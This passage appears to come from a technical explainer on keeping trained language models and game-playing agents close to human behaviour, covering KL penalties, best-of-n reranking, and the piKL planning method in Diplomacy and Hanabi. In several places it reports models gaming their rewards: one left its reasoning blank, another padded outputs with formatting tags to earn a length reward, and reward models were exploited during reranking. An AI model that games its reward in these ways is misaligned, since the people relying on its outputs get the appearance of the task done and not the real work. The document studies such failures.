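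CoKL could help preserve human wording, because gibberish would stay as rare among correct answers as it was under the reference. But the method leaves out any problem for which the reference produced no correct answer, so it provides no anchor on problems that the model learns to solve for the first time.

### Dropping the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL term. *DAPO* (2025) maximizes the reward without a reference model, though it limits the size of each update. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also removes the term. Liu and colleagues name three other projects from 2025 whose developers argued for removal: DeepCoder, VAPO and Skywork Open Reasoner. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) also cites the report on Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, among works that obtained better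 results without the term.

The usual argument for removing the KL term, as Liu and colleagues summarize it, is that a model learning to reason at length naturally moves away from where it started. Removing the term also avoids running a second model on every answer.

The need for a penalty also depends on the type of reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy where their learned reward model was reliable. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution doesn't become less accurate when the prose around the answer changes. Mittal and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on maths with this kind of reward and no penalty, and found that training was stable. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.9% on one test after 500 steps, compared with 66.8% at its best earlier checkpoint.

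Even so, checkable rewards have loopholes. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model sometimes left its reasoning blank and gave only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs just contained extra formatting tags. Removing the KL penalty in the same project easily led to collapse, but a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

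Results from two other projects on models that take images as input also supported keeping the penalty. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports a clear drop in performance without it, especially on questions about three-dimensional space. In *APO* (2025), the model trained without the penalty learned faster and led for most of training, but then declined while the model with the penalty kept improving. The model without the penalty also did worse on general tests throughout.

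Liu and colleagues suggest that the disagreement depends on the starting model, and that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models with no supervised training in reasoning. Their own model had such training, and they found that a small penalty made its reinforcement training more stable and kept its outputs more varied. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, but Mittal's models had also been through instruction training and did well without a penalty.

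### How far a policy moves by itself

A policy trained without a KL penalty can stay fairly close to its starting point because it learns only from answers it already gives. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or using software tools. For each task they trained dozens of versions, some with supervised learning and others with GRPO, using a success-or-failure reward and no KL term. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. When the models had learned the new task about equally well, the supervised ones had forgotten much more, while the reinforcement-trained models' benchmark scores barely changed.

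They found that the forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. In the language models, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image network, which they could train to completion, it explained 96%. Reverse KL explained 93% there, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

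To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science task. Two trained the model on its own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers. Only the source of the answers made a clear difference. Supervised training can also keep a model close to the original. In the image network, supervised training on the correct labels nearest to the original model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

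Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a success-or-failure reward ends at the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. If "balls please" and "balls balls balls" start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and both succeed, while "I'd like the balls" fails, that policy keeps their 2:1 ratio and gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The proof treats each round of training as a complete reweighting of the model's samples. In the earlier table of scores, however, ordinary gradient steps raise a successful message's score in proportion to its current probability, so "balls please" would become increasingly likely relative to "balls balls balls". This bias favours common phrasing over odd phrasing, but it also reduces variety.

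None of this limits drift. Ma's unpenalized model collapsed even though it also learned from its own answers. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on school maths with no penalty, using gentle and aggressive settings. Models that diverged more lost more of their earlier safety and helpfulness training, and helpfulness had nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less. That figure isn't a general threshold, since people liked Ziegler's positive continuations, which had a target of about 0.4 nats per token.

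### Whether the reasoning stays readable

The comparisons of training with and without a penalty mostly report task scores, which don't measure whether a person could follow the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller come closer to measuring this by testing whether other models can follow it.

The best-known case of drift in a large reasoning model comes from DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards without supervised examples, and its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek had kept the KL term, and Mittal and colleagues count R1 among the large training efforts that used one.

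A KL penalty only weakly discourages language mixing because a reference model pretrained on several languages sometimes switches between them too. Suppose the reference switches in one answer out of 1,000 and the policy learns to switch in every answer. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 6.9 nats. At $\beta = 0.02$, this lowers the reward by 0.14, so switching increases the net reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 14 percentage points. At $\beta = 0.001$, a gain of 0.7 points is enough.

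For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. DeepSeek reported that this slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning more readable. The reward doesn't measure whether the words make sense, so Sullivan and Koller's muddled solution about the dog's grooming would receive the full reward because it is entirely in English.

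## Choosing among a frozen model's sentences

Most of the anchors described so far restrain a model while training changes its weights. A developer can instead freeze the weights and use reranking, in which the model writes several candidate sentences, a task score ranks them, and the program sends the best one. All the English comes from the frozen model, and the task score only determines which candidate is sent.

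### A simulated listener

*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) presents an early version of this approach. The system takes two cartoon scenes and describes one so that a person can tell which it is. "The owl is wearing a hat" and "the owl is sitting in the tree" may both be true of the target, but if the other scene has no tree, the second description is much more useful. The system didn't learn this from its training data, because people had written each caption for a single scene with no other in view.

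Andreas and Klein trained two models on these captions. The literal speaker $p_S(d \mid r)$ writes a description $d$ of a scene $r$. The literal listener $p_L(i \mid d, r_1, r_2)$ estimates which of two scenes a description refers to. The full system then works in three steps:

1. Draw $n$ descriptions of the target from the literal speaker.
2. For each one, compute the probability that the literal listener picks the target.
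3. Send the description with the highest score.

They worried that the third step might turn up sentences that get the right response from the listener model but look nothing like human language. So they included the speaker's own probability in the score:

$$\text{score}(d) = p_S(d \mid r)^{\lambda}\; p_L(i \mid d, r_1, r_2)^{1 - \lambda}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.02, a weight so small that a description 1,000 times less likely than another under the speaker is still chosen if it raises the listener's probability of picking the target from 0.80 to 0.93. Even so, raters gave the chosen sentences an average fluency of 4.8 out of 5, the same as when only the speaker's probability counted. With $\lambda = 0$, accuracy was highest but fluency fell.

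With 100 samples, people picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the literal speaker alone and 69% for an earlier method that trained the speaker on contrasting pairs. On pairs that differed by a single object, accuracy was 68%, 53% and 58%, respectively. In development tests, accuracy rose from 66% with one sample to 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

Drawing 100 sentences to send one takes a lot of computation, so Andreas and Klein also trained a single network to imitate the reranker's choices directly. It reached 69% in a test where the reranker reached 83% and the literal speaker 66%, and its gain over the literal speaker was not statistically significant.

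### How far selection can move a distribution

Reranking has a limit that doesn't depend on the score. A program can send a sentence $y$ only if $y$ is among the $n$ samples, so whatever the selection rule,

$$\pi(y) \;\le\; 1 - (1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^n \;\le\; n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model and $\pi$ is the distribution of the sentences it ends up sending. No sentence can become more than $n$ times as likely as before. The ratio inside the KL divergence is therefore at most $n$ everywhere, which gives

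$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \ln n$$

or 3.00 nats for 20 samples. The rule can be a simulated listener, a policy trained by reinforcement learning or a set of filters that throw out bad candidates, as in Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy.

A large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty, but no reward can make a reranker choose a sentence that the frozen model didn't sample. If the frozen model writes a certain gibberish string once in a billion messages, a reranker choosing among 20 samples sends it at most once in 50 million. The same limit applies to classes of sentences. If 1% of the frozen model's messages are ungrammatical, at most about 18% of the chosen messages can be, because that is how often a set of 20 samples includes an ungrammatical one.

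Sending the candidate with the highest score, known as best-of-$n$, has a tighter bound. Rank all possible outputs by score and let $u$ be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no single output has much probability, $u$ is uniform for a random sample. The best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

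because the average of $\ln u$ under this density is $-1/n$. At $n = 20$ the result is 2.05 nats, and at $n = 1{,}000$ it is only 5.91.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had given as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. The bound is close to exact when the same output rarely appears twice among the samples. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn.

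The three ways of asking for the balls again have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so best-of-$n$ sends "balls balls balls" whenever it appears among the samples. The bound does not prevent this.

| n | I'd like the balls | balls please | balls balls balls | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
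| 20 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.84 | 2.05 |

Reranking protects well against sentences the frozen model almost never writes, but poorly against bad sentences it writes fairly often. It can also nearly eliminate a common phrasing that scores poorly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n - 1 - \ln n$ on the forward KL, which is 16 nats at $n = 20$.

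These limits apply to a single choice. Over a conversation of ten messages, each chosen as the best of 20 candidates, the total divergence can reach about 20 nats. Raising the sampling temperature to get more varied candidates also loosens the limit, because the limit is relative to the distribution the samples come from.

### Learning to rerank from a game

Andreas and Klein built their listener from human captions and then left it unchanged. Lazaridou and colleagues asked whether a speaker could learn to rerank from the game's rewards. They used the same collection of about 10,000 cartoon scenes and made two test sets of 1,000 pairs each, one with dissimilar scenes and one with similar ones.

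The listener model that supplied the reward came in two versions. The joint listener learned alongside the speaker. The researchers trained the fixed listener beforehand on human captions chosen to share few words with the other scene's captions, then froze it.

Their rerankers draw 20 captions from a frozen captioning model, which receives only the target image. A small trainable part, which receives both images, then assigns a probability to each candidate. REINFORCE updates this part and nothing else in the speaker. Let $s$ be a candidate, $u$ the pair of images, $t$ the position of the target and $u_t$ the target image. The first design, a product of experts, uses

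$$\pi(s \mid u, t) \;\propto\; p_\theta(s \mid u, t)\; p_{\text{cap}}(s \mid u_t)^{\lambda_s}$$

The second factor is the captioning model's probability, which drops out when $\lambda_s = 0$. The program computes the first factor by merging the two images into one vector and measuring how well each candidate's words match it.

The noisy-channel reranker uses Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(s \mid u, t) \;\propto\; p_\theta(t \mid s, u)\; p_{\text{cap}}(s \mid u_t)$$

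The first factor is now the speaker's own model of a listener. The program scores the candidate caption's words against each image separately and turns the two scores into a probability that the listener picks the target. A caption that fits both images equally well gets 0.5, however well it fits. This is close to Andreas and Klein's score, except that the listener model is learned by trial and error in the game.

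For comparison, Lazaridou and colleagues trained a speaker from scratch on the reward, fine-tuned the captioning model on the reward with and without a KL penalty, and trained a multi-task speaker on both the reward and human captions. The table shows results for the similar pairs, with training against the joint listener. The first three columns of numbers give the share of correct picks, with 400 human judgments for each speaker. Fluency is the log-probability of a message under a language model that doesn't receive the image, and fit is its log-probability under a captioning model that does.

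| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People | Fluency | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.98 | – | 0.50 | – | – |
| Captioning model, best of 20 by likelihood | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −8.71 | −7.77 |
| Captioning model, likeliest word each time | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −8.63 | −7.72 |
| Reward fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −442.00 | −279.55 |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | −11.75 | −10.78 |
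| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −18.08 | −19.67 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −10.68 | −10.64 |
| Product of experts, λs = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −10.18 | −8.79 |
| Product of experts, λs = 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 | −8.95 | −7.94 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −10.02 | −8.59 |

Every speaker did worse with people than the plain captioning model if the reward could change its captioning weights. The KL penalty restored nearly all of the lost fluency, from −442 to −11.75, but human accuracy only rose from 0.62 to 0.69. A larger caption weight also improved the multi-task speaker's fluency, but not its accuracy with people. That speaker's success with the joint listener was 0.94, so most of what it had learned about telling the scenes apart was useful only to the listener it trained with.

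The rerankers matched or beat the captioning model, but only the noisy channel was significantly better, scoring 0.86 against 0.78. That is close to the 0.87 that people reached with human captions picked for the contrast. With 400 judgments, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the product of experts may be no better than the captioning model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the weights, because the rerankers received the second image while the fine-tuned speaker received only the target. The captioning model had no place for another image, so the fine-tuned speaker could learn which words tend to help but not which would help with a particular pair. Lazaridou and colleagues also suggest that the fine-tuned speaker had a harder search, since it chose among 2,685 words at every step instead of among 20 finished sentences.

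### Rewards from a fixed listener

The fixed listener predicted human accuracy fairly well for the speakers in the table, all of which had trained with a different listener. Lazaridou and colleagues then used the fixed listener to reward four of these speakers.

| Speaker | Fixed listener | People | People, after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
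| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Product of experts, λs = 0 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Noisy channel | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Training with a fixed listener helped the product of experts and the fine-tuned speaker, but the fine-tuned speaker still did slightly worse with people than a captioning model with no reward training. The fixed listener also predicted human accuracy less well once speakers trained on it, overestimating it by 12 points for the multi-task speaker and 7 for the product of experts. Its estimate stayed within a point only for the noisy channel. The noisy channel's structure may help, because it can favour a sentence only by comparing how well the words fit each image.

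### Wrong words from an unchanged model

The product-of-experts speaker with $\lambda_s = 0$ wrote "the tent is in the tree", with "tree" standing for the ground. Its captioning model stayed frozen, so the shift in meaning came from selecting among that model's sentences, not from a change in its weights.

Suppose a captioning model wrongly puts the tent in a tree in 3% of its captions for camping scenes. The chance that at least one of 20 samples contains this error is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or 46%. If the joint listener has learned to associate "tree" with the right scene, the reranker earns reward by choosing the faulty caption whenever one appears, so nearly half of the messages about camping scenes could contain the error.

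With $\lambda_s = 1$, the captioning model's low probability for such a sentence counts against it, and the speaker wrote "mike and jenny are sitting on the ground" for the same scene. The correction works only if the captioning model assigns the mistake a lower probability than the alternatives. It does not help against private meanings for true sentences, which appeared even when the candidates were human-written captions.

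### A good sentence has to be among the samples

Sampling only from the frozen model keeps gibberish rare, but it also keeps good, unusual sentences rare. If the model writes a suitable sentence with probability $q$, a reranker needs about $3/q$ samples for a 95% chance of getting one. That means about 300 samples at $q = 1\%$ and 30,000 at $q = 0.01\%$, and the program has to generate and score them all.

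In the guessing game, the captioning model already described the right picture, so $q$ was high. Lazaridou and colleagues expected poor results from a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might be unrelated to the situation. *Colors in Context* (2017) describes the same tradeoff in Andreas and Klein's system, where sampling from the literal speaker narrows the search and keeps the utterances human-like.

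Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that rarity also magnifies errors in the score. They measure how well the frozen model covers the outputs of a better policy $\pi^*$ by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If $\pi^*$ produces only the suitable sentences, in the same proportions as the frozen model, $C$ is $1/q$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the score on the frozen model's samples. In the worst case, any method based on sampling and scoring falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in true reward. For $q = 1\%$ and an error of 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.125. More samples can't remove this loss, because it comes from errors in the score.

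### When more samples make the choice worse

A larger $n$ would never hurt if the score were perfect, but an imperfect score often overestimates the quality of the highest-scoring candidate, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overvalued the item.

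The damage can be severe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a learned reward model to choose among them. The table gives accuracy at the number of samples that produced the highest accuracy, then at 512. The penalty in the last two rows lowers the score of unusual answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
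|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

At $n = 512$, the divergence from the frozen model is at most 5.24 nats for a whole answer, less than the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for 24 tokens. Every answer was sampled from the unchanged model. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell by nine-tenths despite this small KL divergence. Yu and colleagues found that the reward model gave higher scores to long, elaborate answers, whether or not they were right.

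The penalty is the error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the Llama model. The error is larger on unusual answers. On the two harder sets, picking the most typical answer, the one with the smallest penalty, worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model's score.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why accuracy can rise and then fall. Best-of-$n$ picks a right answer only if the top score among the right answers exceeds the top score among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers. The top score among $n$ samples is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. With few samples the means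 matter most, and with many the spreads do. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the two top scores meet at about

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Beyond that point, wrong answers are chosen more and more often, and accuracy eventually falls toward zero. For means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, $n^\star$ is about 7, but it rises to about 260 if the larger standard deviation is 1.3. A developer would therefore have to know the standard deviations quite precisely to use the formula.

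Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread, so drawing more samples can make the top-scoring answer more likely to be wrong. They also tested a rule that estimates $n^\star$ from the scores alone by fitting two normal distributions and assuming that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, the rule stops once the number drawn exceeds the estimate. With a reward model especially prone to this failure, the rule improved accuracy on problems where extra samples hurt and saved computation, but it didn't raise accuracy where extra samples helped.

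Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as $n$ grows, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. They claim it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose answers are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-$n$ picks a good answer then rises from 45% at $n = 1$ to 74% at $n = 5$, falls to 5% at $n = 500$ and rises to almost 100% at $n = 100{,}000$. We can expect a single reversal when quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls.

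Their remedy is soft best-of-$n$, which chooses less greedily by picking candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$. As $n$ grows, it approaches the best policy under a KL penalty. In a simulation where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $\beta$ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached around 50. Finding that $\beta$ requires true quality ratings for a sample of answers. Huang and colleagues instead accept or reject samples so that the result stays close to the frozen model under a different divergence, and they prove that their method doesn't get worse as $n$ increases.

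These experiments measured correct answers or general quality, not whether people understood a message. In Andreas and Klein's game, which people judged, accuracy still rose slightly between 100 and 1,000 samples. Their score included the speaker's probability for each sentence, which lowers the rank of unusual sentences much as Yu's penalty does.

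## Planning that stays close to human play

A program's moves in a game can drift away from human play, just as its sentences can drift away from human language. When a game calls for cooperation, players read intentions into each other's moves, and a program that has trained only against copies of itself may make moves that people misread. Researchers at Meta studied this problem in the board game Diplomacy. Their method, piKL, adds a KL penalty to the planning that chooses each move.

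Diplomacy is a game for seven players on a map of Europe. The map has 75 regions, 34 of them supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. On every turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's. If the game ends in a draw, a common scoring rule gives a player with $C_i$ centres a score of $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. The scores add up to 1, so the average is 1/7, or 14.3%.

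Players rarely win Diplomacy without help. In the full game they negotiate in private, but in no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, they can communicate only through their orders. For example, a player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit.

### Conventions that people don't share

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold in games that involve cooperation, because many conventions work equally well among players who share them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example of such a convention.

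DORA, the agent introduced in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned Diplomacy without any human games. On each turn, one network proposes plausible actions for every player and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. An algorithm then looks for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both networks start random and learn from the equilibria found during self-play.

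DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. With seven players, a single DORA among agents built from human data did no better than average, while a single human-data agent among DORAs lost by a wide margin. In the seven-player game, DORA had learned to play well only with partners that behaved like itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of DORA whose networks had first learned from human games, but its moves still diverged from human ones as self-play went on. Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier addressed this kind of divergence by combining self-play with examples of human behaviour, much like the supervised updates used for language models. According to *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), the examples let self-play reach the existing convention from more starting points.

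### How piKL chooses a move

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, begin with an anchor policy $\tau$, a network trained to imitate human moves. They then give each player $i$ the utility

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. The penalty is the same reverse KL as in RLHF, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. But the value of a move now depends on what everyone else does on the same turn, so the program has to work out a policy for each player together.

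It does this by simulating the turn many times with a method called hedge. In each round, every player samples an action, and the program updates each action's regret, which is the extra reward the player would have earned by always choosing that action instead of following the policies it used. Hedge then makes actions with higher regret exponentially more likely in the next round.

The version with an anchor, piKL-hedge, uses the rule

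$$\pi_i^t(a) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\}$$

Here $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average reward that action $a$ would have earned against the other players' sampled actions so far. It differs from the average regret by the same amount for every action, and this difference cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The term $\lambda \ln \tau_i(a)$ lowers the probability of actions people rarely take. The temperature $\kappa$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, makes the early rounds less sensitive to a handful of samples. With $\lambda = 0$, the rule is ordinary hedge.

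Once $\kappa$ is close to zero and the averages have settled, the rule becomes

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty in language-model training.

Suppose people choose a familiar move, worth 0.1, 80% of the time and a bolder move, worth 0.3, 20% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, the planner chooses the familiar move with a probability of about 0.77, close to the human rate. At $\lambda = 0.1$, that probability falls to about 0.35. The two moves are equally likely at $\lambda = 0.2/\ln 4$, or about 0.14.

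Jacob and colleagues take the average policy over all $T$ rounds, $\bar\pi_i$, as the result, and prove that it satisfies

$$\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) \;\le\; D_i + R_i^T / T$$

$D_i$ is an upper bound on the player's rewards, and $R_i^T$ is the regret measured with the penalized utility. With a suitable step size, $R_i^T$ grows only logarithmically, so the limit on the divergence approaches $D_i/\lambda_i$. This is because playing $\tau$ incurs no penalty, so a player benefits from departing from it only if the extra reward offsets the penalty, and that extra reward can't exceed $D_i$.

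The guarantee is loose. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, it limits the divergence from the anchor only to 10 nats. In the two-move example, the actual divergence is 0.47 nats, and no policy can exceed 1.61 nats.

A small $\lambda$ may also leave more than one convention stable. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise, with an anchor policy that keeps right 90% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, the only equilibrium has both keeping right 96% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$, there is also an equilibrium in which both keep left more than 99.9% of the time. Planning is still more likely to settle on the human convention, because the anchor favours the right in the early rounds. But if both drivers already kept left, a penalty this weak wouldn't make them switch to the right.

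### The penalty already inside tree search

In chess and Go, players take turns and hide nothing, and a standard planning method already contains a similar penalty. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, explores possible continuations of the game and repeatedly tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $n(a)$ counts how often it has tried the action, $N$ is the total for all actions and $c$ is a constant. In AlphaZero, $\tau$ comes from the program's own network. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the share of visits each action receives approximately maximizes

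$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \lambda_N \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

So tree search penalizes the forward KL, and the penalty weakens as the search gets longer. The exact solution is the best policy under a forward penalty, as given earlier for language models, with $\tau$ as the reference and $Q$ as the reward. For the familiar move and the bold one, the two directions give these results:

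| λ | Reverse KL (piKL) | Forward KL (tree search) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.76, 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000001, almost 1 | 0.04, 0.96 |

In this example, the direction matters only when the penalty is weak. Jacob and colleagues likewise say the exact form of the penalty was not critical for their purposes.

They tested tree search with anchors trained on human games. For chess, they used Maia, a set of models that each imitate online players of a particular rating. For Go, they trained a model on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human move and how often the program beat its own anchor. Each search had 50 steps, so $\lambda$ is roughly $c/7$.

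| c | Chess: match with 1900-rated players | Chess: wins | Go: match with professionals | Go: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Moving some distance away from the imitation model made the program play more like people, probably because people plan ahead, which the imitation model does poorly. The gains fit this explanation. Search added 1.1 percentage points for players rated around 1900 but only 0.2 for those rated around 1100. For the stronger group, it added 0.8 points in the fastest games and 2.2 in the slowest, though the 2.2 figure has a standard error of about 0.6.

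The gains in accuracy are small, and the researchers measured strength only against the anchors, not against people. Still, unregularized programs predict human moves far less accurately. Three versions of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, matched the professionals' moves about 35% to 43% of the time.

### Diplomacy and Hanabi

On every turn in Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues sampled up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy. A value network trained on human games estimated the outcome of each combination of actions, and piKL-hedge computed the policies. The researchers then played one copy of the planner against six copies of the imitation policy.

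| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% |

Jacob and colleagues found that at $\lambda = 0.1$, the planner predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as high. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored higher than unregularized search and predicted human orders about 6% better. In a more varied pool of programs, its advantage over unregularized search was small, at 32.9% against 31.3%.

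The planners without a penalty also chose among actions sampled from the imitation policy, but they predicted human moves poorly. As with reranking, the final choices can be atypical of people even when the candidates are plausible.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is closer to conversation. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own, and they share a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers. Experienced players follow conventions that give hints extra meaning. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy $\tau$ on about 236,000 two-player games, then estimated the value $Q(a)$ of each action $a$ by simulating the rest of the game with that policy. They chose each action with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

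| Policy | Human moves predicted | Score out of 25, both players planning |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |

(The values of $\lambda$ are larger than in Diplomacy because the rewards are on a larger scale.)

The penalty raised both the score and the accuracy. Each planner assumes that its partner follows the imitation policy, which becomes less accurate as the partner moves away from that policy. Jacob and colleagues found that the regularized players avoided many blunders while keeping humanlike signalling conventions. Imitation scored low partly because the players sampled their actions. When they always took the most likely action instead, imitation alone scored 19.7. None of these games had a human partner.

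### One λ for other players, another for the agent

Using a single $\lambda$ assumes that all players are equally careful. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution over several values, in a method called distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL). In each round of planning, every player draws a $\lambda$ from the distribution and uses the piKL rule with that value. A high value represents a player who follows human habit, while a low value represents one who looks harder for the best move.

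Mixing values of $\lambda$ lets the planner account for human mistakes. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.01, it would predict that a person chooses the familiar but worse move from the earlier example about once in 120 million turns. Drawing $\lambda$ with equal probability from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 would raise the predicted rate to about 9%.

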